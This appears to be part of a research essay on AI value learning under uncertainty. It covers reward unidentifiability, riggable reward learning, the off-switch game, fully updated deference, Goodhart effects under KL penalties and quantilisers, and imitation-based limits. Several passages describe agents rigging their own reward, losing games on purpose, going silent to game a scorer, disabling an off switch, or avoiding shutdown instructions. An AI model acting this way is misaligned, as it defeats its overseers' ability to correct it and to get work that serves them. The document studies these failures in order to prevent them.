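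Neither alternative needs a common scale, but both can leave the agent without guidance. In the running example, a partial ordering that ranks one action above another only when A and B both do so ranks no pair of actions, because A and B order every pair differently. Eckersley lists options for this case, such as asking a human, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option, and concedes that none of these is ideal. With an uncertain ordering, the agent could take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the next highest by some margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. At equal credences, Actions 1 and 3 are equally likely to be best, so the agent asks. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, with a margin of 0.1, it takes Action 1, even if Action 1 would be catastrophic under B.

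Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and there is reason to doubt the conjecture. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that keeps its options open while it waits for instructions may also prevent people from correcting it.

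## What can count as evidence about designers' values

An agent cannot learn which candidate utility function is right by choosing a scale for the candidates. To learn whether the owner wants a footbridge, the contractor has to watch or ask the owner, and then assume something about how wishes lead to actions and answers. An owner who walks along the stream every day without crossing it may have no interest in the other side, or may want to cross but need a bridge.

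### Any behaviour fits any objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person's planner therefore contains all of their skills, habits and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ has to find a planner $f$ and a reward function $R$ for which $f(R)=\pi$.

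A basic result is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner $f$ maps $R$ to $\pi$. To prove this, let $f$ return $\pi$ for every reward function; then $f(R)=\pi$.

Planners that respond to the reward can cause the same problem as that one, which does not. Suppose a designer always chooses Action 1 over Action 2 and Action 2 over Action 3. A designer who holds A and picks the best action would do this, but so would one who holds B and picks the worst, because A and B rank the actions in opposite orders. A choice between Action 2 and a coin toss between Actions 1 and 3 could separate the two. The designer who maximises A would take the toss, which has an expected value of 0.65 under A, compared with 0.6 for Action 2. The designer who minimises B would take Action 2, which has a value of 0.3 under B, compared with an expected 0.6 for the toss. But no gamble can separate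 a designer who maximises A from one who minimises $-A$, because they always make the same choices.

Bayes' rule can't fill the gap without a prior over planners. Let the agent start with even credences in A and B, and let $r$ be the probability that its designers pick what they consider best, as opposed to worst. After it sees them prefer Action 1, its credence in A is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 r}{\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12(1-r)}=r.$$

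The agent's assumption about the designers' rationality, $r$, determines what it infers from their choice. With $r=1/2$ it learns nothing and still takes Action 3. It takes Action 1 only if $r$ was above 8/13 from the start, and watching the designers repeat their choice does not change $r$.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some disappear if the observer sees an ideally rational person act in enough different environments. Another is the scale of the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity harmless, but it matters to an agent that averages several reward functions. Uncertainty about the planner is more serious because it remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

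### Why a simplicity prior does not help

Theories about the physical world face a similar gap, since many laws fit any finite set of measurements. The usual remedy is to prefer simple laws. For pairs of planners and reward functions, however, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest ones include some absurd ones:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ regardless of the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
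| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | The person never makes a mistake |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, otherwise 0 | Everything the person does is a mistake |

Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can generate $\pi$, so describing the pair also describes $\pi$, to within a few bits. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. Each pair in the table adds only a few bits to $\pi$, so each is about as short as possible.

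An account of someone's values and mistakes that people would find reasonable has to include more detail than an absurd one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of every such bias. If it takes 30 more bits to describe than an absurd account, a simplicity prior gives it about a billionth of the absurd account's credence.

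Simplicity is not enough to distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back produces the same behaviour and adds only a few bits to the description.

The results about the absurd pairs and the reversed sign are proven, assuming the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that reasonable accounts are longer is only a plausible conjecture. Counting running time as well as length doesn't fix the simplicity prior. Requiring only a simple reward function doesn't fix it either, because no reward function is simpler than one that is always zero.

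People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The value assumed for the designers' skill $\kappa$ in inverse reward design is one example. KL regularisation and quantilisation don't have to separate the wants behind the trusted policy from the mistakes, but they still need the normative assumption that the policy is acceptable on average.

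Examining how a person reasons might supply some of the missing evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confident play as a sign that he has the stronger hand. Both explanations predict the same call. If Alice were a program, an observer could check how it estimated her chances. The observer would conclude that she wanted the money if the program used the cards, and that she wanted Bob to win if it used his manner. But the observer would still need to know what each part of the program, or of a brain, represents.

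### How much an ignorant agent can lose

An agent that accepts no normative assumption remains ignorant of its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved for corrupted rewards. Let the regret $\text{Reg}(\pi,R)$ be the difference between the best expected return possible under $R$ and the return from $\pi$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\text{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

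Whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

To see why, let $M$ be the worst possible regret, and suppose that a policy $\pi'$ incurs it under the reward function $R'$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for $R'$, and let $V$ be the expected return under $R'$. If rewards can take any value between −1 and 1, then $-R'$ is also a possible reward function, and

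$$\text{Reg}(\pi,R')=V(\pi^*)-V(\pi),\qquad \text{Reg}(\pi,-R')\ge V(\pi)-V(\pi').$$

The two regrets add up to at least $V(\pi^*)-V(\pi')=M$, so one of them is at least $M/2$.

In the three-action example, if A is paired with its mirror image, which gives the actions utilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the worst possible regret is 0.5. A coin toss between Actions 1 and 3 has a regret of 0.25 under both utility functions, and no policy can guarantee less.

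### Evidence that the agent can steer

Even if the designers specify how their behaviour relates to their values, the agent may be able to influence the behaviour it learns from. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that updates its values from experience as selecting its future values.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the danger with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child can expect a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about its parents:

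| Belief about the parents | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have been better under either reward function, since the child would have had the same prospects without losing the point.

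If the parents agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment, including what each parent would say, and let $h$ be everything the agent has done and seen. The process is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities $\eta(R\mid\mu)$, which do not depend on the agent's actions, such that

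$$\Pr(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu \eta(R\mid\mu)\Pr(\mu\mid h).$$

This condition restores ordinary Bayesian behaviour. The agent's actions can affect what it learns about the environment, but not which reward function is correct in that environment.

When the parents answer independently, the process is not riggable, because the average answer is the same whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is the right career if it asks her, or medicine if it asks him, and no fact about that world could make both conclusions correct.

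A process that is influenceable but not riggable can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is assigned White or Black by a coin toss and is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can reverse the rule and be rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win, so reversing the rule does not change the average reward function. But the program reverses it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

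The researchers also prove that any unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The reward functions this requires can be odd. In the example where the parents answer independently, one reward function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent work out what it would have learned under some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope within the next hour. The agent can write its own reward in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the reward people would have written had they never turned it on, it gains nothing by doing so.

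A test of the idea used a small grid world where the agent could visit either parent, collect money worth 10 to a banker, or collect a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The mother's answer was correct by stipulation.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
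| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent never asked. It could predict their answer, but its rule gave each career a weight of one half until it heard that answer, so it went for the money. In the first row, it walked to the mother to hear an answer it could also predict. The researchers built these tiny experiments to show such faults, so the results are little evidence of how common the faults would be in practice. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore requires designers to decide a great deal in advance, such as what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

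### What an unsure agent gains by deferring

When people's behaviour reliably reflects their values, uncertainty about those values can give an agent a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that serves a human but does not know how much she would value a proposed action. Let $U$ be the action's value to her, and let switching the robot off have value 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision.

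Acting is worth $\mathbb E[U]$ and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows $U$ and chooses rationally, she allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb E[U],0).$$

Since $\max(U,0)-U=\max(-U,0)$, this is the same as

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

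The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The human's decision depends on which candidate utility function is right, so the spread of the prior matters here as well as its mean.

In the running example, suppose the agent proposes Action 3, and switching it off returns the task to people who follow the trusted policy. If A is right, the designers stop the agent and get 0.743. If B is right, they let it continue and get 1.0. If the agent gives A and B equal credence, waiting is worth about 0.87, compared with 0.70 for acting at once and 0.50 for switching off.

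The argument relies on the human's decision carrying information about $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would only mix the results of acting and switching off, and so could never beat the better of the two. Real people fall somewhere between these cases. Let $h(U)$ now be the probability that the human allows the action, and suppose that the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $m>0$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For a normal variable, $\mathbb E[U\,h(U)]=m\,\mathbb E[h(U)]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[h'(U)]$. Subtracting $m$, the value of acting at once, gives

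$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[h'(U)]-m\big(1-\mathbb E[h(U)]\big).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as often as the human would press it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

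Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Why the incentive to defer can disappear

The gain from waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If its credence in A falls to 0.05, waiting before Action 3 gains only 0.017, so a loss of 0.02 from delay is enough to make it act at once. The agent also tolerates less human error. At equal credences, it should wait as long as the designers make the wrong decision less than about 32 percent of the time. With a credence of 0.05 in A, that limit falls to 2.4 percent.

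The MIRI article *Problem of fully updated deference* presents a stronger objection. An agent that can learn from people's behaviour does better by learning everything they know and then carrying on than by letting them stop it. In the running example, an agent that sees its designers reach for the switch can conclude that A is right. If it then disables the switch and takes Action 1, it gets 0.9 instead of 0.743. Over both candidates, this plan averages 0.95, compared with 0.87 for accepting shutdown. The agent values the designers' decision as information but has no reason to let it take effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information.

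The agent also doesn't have to resolve its uncertainty if it can find a good compromise. An AI unsure whether people want paperclips or staples might do better on average by filling half the universe with each than by leaving people in charge. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes another AI, which is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about their favourite colour. This AI has a reason to ask about colours but no reason to let people stop it from making paperclips.

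All this is harmless if the agent learns the right utility function. For this reason, the forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* denies that the objection counts strongly against designing agents to be uncertain about utility, though it does not claim that the approach works. According to a commenter on the post, many researchers doubt that anyone can write down a learning procedure that reaches the right answer even with unlimited data. They want agents to accept correction so that people don't have to solve that problem first, and uncertainty alone can't make an agent accept correction once it has used all the evidence. The objection is serious because behaviour reveals so little about values without normative assumptions.

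*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can remove the incentive to obey. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent serves a human whose reward function it has to learn.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The agent also has a 10 percent chance of having a sign error in its code, which makes it compute the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$. The faulty agent values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about $\theta$.

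The human therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, or 2.5 on average, and she can never gain more than 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it. If programmers hard-code the agent to obey the instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. But a faulty agent will avoid the situations in which the instruction works if it can. Rewarding agents for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because agents without the error would shut down too. The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume that the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ and the reward are correct.

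### Formal work since the original game

Later models show that the original result depends on what each side knows. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a value-learning agent shuts down when asked if four conditions hold, including that the human never asks unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even though the human is perfectly rational, and letting the two communicate a little can make the AI defer less often. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent may not value learning, or may not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

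*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of the original argument. In its model, when the human is only partly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty alone is not sufficient.

Other researchers try to make agents defer without relying on uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent defers because of the rewards it has learned to expect from oversight. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a goal so that an agent pursuing it has no incentive to stop people from changing the goal.

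In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the idea that an uncertain agent will listen to requests to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that updates on it may well comply. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects an agent to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning must explain why it would be so confused about human preferences, or care so little about them.

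The request's effect depends on the agent's prior and on the link it assumes between the designers' objections and their values. Suppose designers are nine times as likely to object to Action 3 if A is right as if B is right. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in A raises it to 0.79 when they object, and gives up Action 3. An agent that started at 0.01 rises only to 0.08 and goes ahead. An agent that thinks its designers object at random learns nothing from the objection. Thorstad is right that resistance needs an explanation, but Carey's sign error provides one without requiring the agent to be indifferent to people.

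### Values as facts or as choices

So far we have assumed that the designers have a true utility function that the agent might discover. The prior is then a credence that can be more or less accurate, and the usual argument for averaging applies.

Some evidence suggests that people settle part of what they value only when asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that question order changes people's answers about their own values, and that some people change their minds about which choices are rational after hearing an argument. Americans and Indians also explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A description of what someone truly wants would therefore partly reflect who wrote it and how they asked the questions.

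Suppose the designers endorse A when someone describes Action 1 first, and B when someone describes Action 3 first. If there is a fact about what they value, at least one order of questions misleads them, and the agent can have a credence about which. Order effects don't rule this view out, because even a fixed quantity can be hard to measure. But if the questions partly create the answer, there may be no fact for a credence of one half to be about. Giving A and B a weight of one half each then amounts to deciding that both orders should count equally.

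Fixing a procedure can turn a choice of this kind back into a question of fact. In the career experiment, the counterfactual agent learned in the ordinary Bayesian way because it was trying to find out what the mother would say. But the researchers had stipulated that her answer was correct, and the agent could not have learned that by asking either parent. Similarly, designers could define their values as whatever they would endorse after hearing both descriptions and thinking for a week. The agent could then assign credences to what they would endorse, but choosing the procedure would still mean deciding whose answers count and under what conditions.

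Whether values are facts also affects the defence of averaging. At even weights, averaging gives 0.4 under A and 1.0 under B, while bargaining from the lowest utilities gives 0.65 and 0.60. If one candidate is true and each is equally likely, bargaining lowers expected utility by 0.075 with no benefit in return. If the weights instead express a policy choice, neither candidate is the true one, so that figure is not an expected loss and designers might reasonably prefer the more even result. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, which would be one way to reach such a compromise.

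Averaging can still be defended as a policy for a long run of decisions, because it follows each set of answers on the decisions that matter most according to that set. This defence requires a common scale and a reasonable balance of decisions over time, but neither set of answers has to be true.

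## When proxy errors are extreme or the trusted policy is unreliable

A KL penalty and a quantiliser both keep the agent near behaviour that people trust. This helps only if the proxy's errors are tolerable under that behaviour and the behaviour deserves the trust. A real proxy might overrate a few strange actions by thousands of points, a problem that doesn't appear in the three-action example because all its utilities lie between 0 and 1. The second condition is a problem for language models, whose trusted policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write.

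### Light and heavy tails

Let $X$ be the proxy's error for an action drawn from the trusted policy, meaning the action's score minus its true utility. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, for every $t>0$,

$$e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)\to\infty\quad\text{as }x\to\infty.$$

Normal errors are light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity. The difference is small for moderate errors and enormous for extreme ones:

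| Size of error, $x$ | Chance of a larger one if it falls as $e^{-x}$ | Chance of a larger one if it falls as $1/x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in $10^{43}$ | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in $10^{434}$ | 1 in a million |

A language model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so the proxy errors on them are bounded. But these errors can still follow a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide enough range that the bound makes no practical difference.

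### A large false gain at a small divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can't contain heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the proxy overrates some action by $x$, and the trusted policy takes that action with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent that otherwise follows the trusted policy can raise this probability to $\delta$ at a divergence of roughly $\delta\ln(\delta/\varepsilon)$. Its proxy score then rises by about $\delta x$. The table sets $\delta=10/x$, so that the false gain is always 10 points:

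| Error, $x$ | Probability, $\delta$ | Divergence if $\varepsilon=1/x^2$ | Divergence if $\varepsilon=e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 9.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.092 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the agent gets the same 10 points with less and less divergence. Even at β = 100, the penalty in the last row is only 0.016. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 because actions with larger errors are correspondingly rarer.

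The agent in the last row follows the trusted policy 99.999 percent of the time, so if true utilities lie between 0 and 1, its average true utility must be close to the trusted policy's. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where an agent gets a huge proxy reward but no more true utility than the trusted policy. This is a failure of optimisation and need not be a disaster in the world.

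The general proof uses the same move. The agent picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of errors above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average error. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, then for any $a>0$, $\Pr(X>t)$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough. The divergence is then below $ac$, so the agent can make it arbitrarily small. The result also applies to language models because a model that adjusts the probability of each next word can produce any distribution over finished texts.

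Errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility are much less harmful. Write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each action's trusted probability by

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ has the same average at every level of true utility. As long as that average is finite, the agent achieves the same true utility as if it had optimised $V$ directly with the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that expected true utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero, if $V$ has no upper bound. For a heavy-tailed error, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite, so the agent can always find a policy with a higher penalised score, and no optimal policy exists.

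The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with true utility. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. An agent at the target can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. It can also let its ordinary answers get worse, which leaves more of the allowed divergence for the exploits.

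A bounded reward would prevent the problem but may create another. For instance, if designers clip the profits of a stock-trading agent, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### The same errors under a quantiliser

A quantiliser can raise an action's probability from $\varepsilon$ to at most $\varepsilon/q$. If the trusted policy takes an action one time in a million and the proxy overrates it by 1,000, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ gains at most 0.01 points from that error, while the KL-regularised agent gained 10. The $1/q$ limit on average hidden costs also applies to the average size of the proxy's error, however heavy the tail, as long as that average is finite under the trusted policy.

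Limiting the false gain does not guarantee that true utility improves. A quantiliser samples from the trusted policy but keeps only actions whose score exceeds a threshold, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* also covers this kind of selection. When the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the average true utility of the selected actions returns to the trusted policy's average as the threshold rises.

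A small example shows the rise and fall. Let half of trusted actions have a true utility of 1 and half a true utility of 0. In one case the errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of 1 or more; in the other they are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The average true utility of a quantiliser's actions is then:

| $q$ | Heavy-tailed errors | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
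| 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.081 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.012 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 0.0012 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Selecting more strictly for high proxy scores keeps improving the chosen actions when the proxy's errors are normally distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, stricter selection helps at first, but the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors, which are as likely to occur for bad actions as for good ones.

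El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found related results by tracking the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a bounded goal, it eventually reaches zero, and further selection then neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors like those in the example, it turns negative, so selecting harder makes the result worse.

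For power-law errors, they suggest that choosing a fraction of options smaller than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ can be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 supports choosing only the top half or so, and 0.99 the top 14 percent. To choose the top 1 percent safely, designers would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures suggest using much larger values of $q$ than the 0.01 in Carey's quantilisers.

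### Errors that depend on true utility

All the reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* includes a simple case in which this assumption fails. True utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Actions with a utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy is exactly right about all the others. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero, yet the highest scores nearly all belong to mediocre actions with lucky errors. The average true utility of the selected actions therefore stops growing instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. Working it through gives 1, because among the mediocre actions the better ones need slightly less luck.)

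*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two kinds of dependence between goal and error in detail. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy raises the goal without limit, whatever their correlation. In the other case, the goal is never negative and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. Selecting scores above $m$ drives the goal towards zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. The goal therefore falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest.

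This harmful kind of dependence is plausible when what designers value is unknown. An action may score well because the proxy omits something, such as people's safety, and be bad for the same reason. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the tail of the error is heaviest where the goal is lowest, selecting for high proxy scores can drive the goal towards minus infinity, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal.

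### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

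Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used optimisation to search for inputs that Starling would score very highly. The best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33, but was so unlike normal text that its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. An agent that produced it 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.35. For the same divergence, a quantiliser could sample from the top 1/600,000 of the chat model's own responses.

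This is decent evidence that heavy tails were not a problem for these two models. But it concerns the tail of the score, and the tail of the error could in principle differ. Measuring the error would require knowing the true value of the strangest texts. The search also covered only a minute part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the models are small and several years old.

### A trusted policy that only predicts people

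So far we have assumed that the trusted policy is reliable. Designers seldom have a formula for what trustworthy people would do, so they train a model to predict it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an agent close to such a model gives little assurance that it will stay close to what those people would do.

One reason is that small divergences don't add up the way distances do. Suppose that trusted people choose evenly between Actions 1 and 2 and never take Action 3, and that the model in the running example gives Action 3 a probability of 0.02 only because the people haven't been fully observed. The people's divergence from the model is then 0.02, so the model is excellent. The agent at β = 0.1 has a divergence of 0.21 from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it takes Action 3 about 12 percent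 of the time and they never do.

The model can't rule out Action 3, because a careful predictor assigns some probability to anything its data don't exclude. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator treats every computer program that could generate behaviour as a hypothesis about the people it imitates, starts with a simplicity prior, and updates on what they do.

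For a program that has predicted the people well, there is a slightly longer program that behaves the same way until some event that has never happened before, then switches to a policy that scores very highly on the proxy. Both have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot separate them. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to describe, the longer program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the credence of the shorter one. The same construction works for every program, so once the event occurs, the imitator gives the high-scoring policy at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total probability.

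An agent can therefore follow that policy for the rest of its life with a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or about $0.69\Delta$ in the natural-log units used above. Here $\Delta$ is the number of bits needed to describe the proxy, the event and the target score, plus a small constant. A proxy that just adds up rewards takes very few bits to describe. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts, how much data the imitator has seen, or how decent the people were.

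More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is worrying only if a near-maximal proxy score is dangerous, as it might be if the agent could get one by seizing control of its own reward. The theorem also describes an imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that this imitator idealises careful, open-minded prediction, so a fault in it gives reason to expect trouble as real predictors improve.

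### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral served as both the trusted policy and the student. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. They limited the agent's total divergence over a 256-token conversation to either 10 or 20.

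The agent learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used most of its divergence in the first few turns to establish the silence. Continuing it added almost no divergence, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the conversation had fallen silent.

When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teacher to the agent's in 85 percent of cases at a divergence budget of 10, and in 89 percent at a budget of 20. A divergence of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence.

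With a total budget of 10, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with a budget of 20 they were more frequent. Designers who watch the average divergence per token would have expected them to be less frequent, since longer conversations have a lower average, but the agent needs to derail the model only once.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, within a small budget, amplify simple behaviour that a predictive model hasn't ruled out. It is only indirect evidence for the theorem, which concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises the proxy, whereas silence is simple anyway. The results come from three training runs at each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth run at a budget of 10 because that agent had learned too little.

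### Asking for help where the imitators disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the people, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose the imitator in the running example has two hypotheses about the people. The first has credence 0.8 and gives the three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0. The second has credence 0.2 and gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The average, weighted by credence, is the trusted policy of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The pessimistic imitator instead uses 0.45, 0.45 and 0, and asks for help with probability 0.10. An agent with a finite divergence from this imitator never takes Action 3.

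If the set contains the true description of the people, the pessimistic probability of each action is never higher than the probability that the people take it. Any policy then diverges at least as much from the pessimistic imitator as from the people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. An earlier theorem guarantees that the true description stays in the set with high probability, if it was among the initial hypotheses and the set is large enough. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

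Nobody has tested this remedy, because the imitator is impossible to compute and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. They hesitate to recommend an ensemble of models unless designers have a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. The remedy also limits an agent to actions that people might take. If B is right, the designers therefore lose the 1.0 that Action 3 would have brought them, unless the people who answer the call for help suggest that action.

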